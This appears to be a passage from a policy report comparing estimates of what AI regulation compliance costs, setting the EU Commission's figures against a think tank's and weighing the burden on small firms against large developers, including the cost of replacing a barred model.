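When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €400,000. The Commission had a reason to prefer a low estimate because it wanted legislators to accept its proposal, while the think tank's supporters had a reason to prefer a high one.

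Much of the gap arises because the larger estimate assumes that a company must set up a quality management system from nothing and maintain it. A medical device maker already has such a system, but a start-up with ten programmers probably does not, so both estimates could be roughly right for different companies. Neither measures the cost of following three jurisdictions' rules on general-purpose models.

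The most expensive duties, such as safety frameworks, model reports and yearly audits, fall almost entirely on companies that can pay for them. The revenue threshold in the American state laws spares small developers, and few small firms can afford a training run large enough to trigger the EU's extra duties.

The claim is much stronger for rules that apply regardless of size. Suppose the Dutch audio-guide firm spends €60,000 in its first year on legal advice, marking software and records for the EU and California. That would be 1.5% of its revenue, but only about 0.003% for a company with revenue of €2 billion. The larger company would face many more duties, but it would also have staff lawyers and could spread the cost over millions of customers.

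Replacing a model that a government has barred might cost the Dutch firm more than compliance. The House committees say that replacing a model inside a product can take months of work. A big company can keep a second model ready, but a firm with 30 employees has probably built everything on the cheapest good model it could find, which in 2026 is often Chinese.
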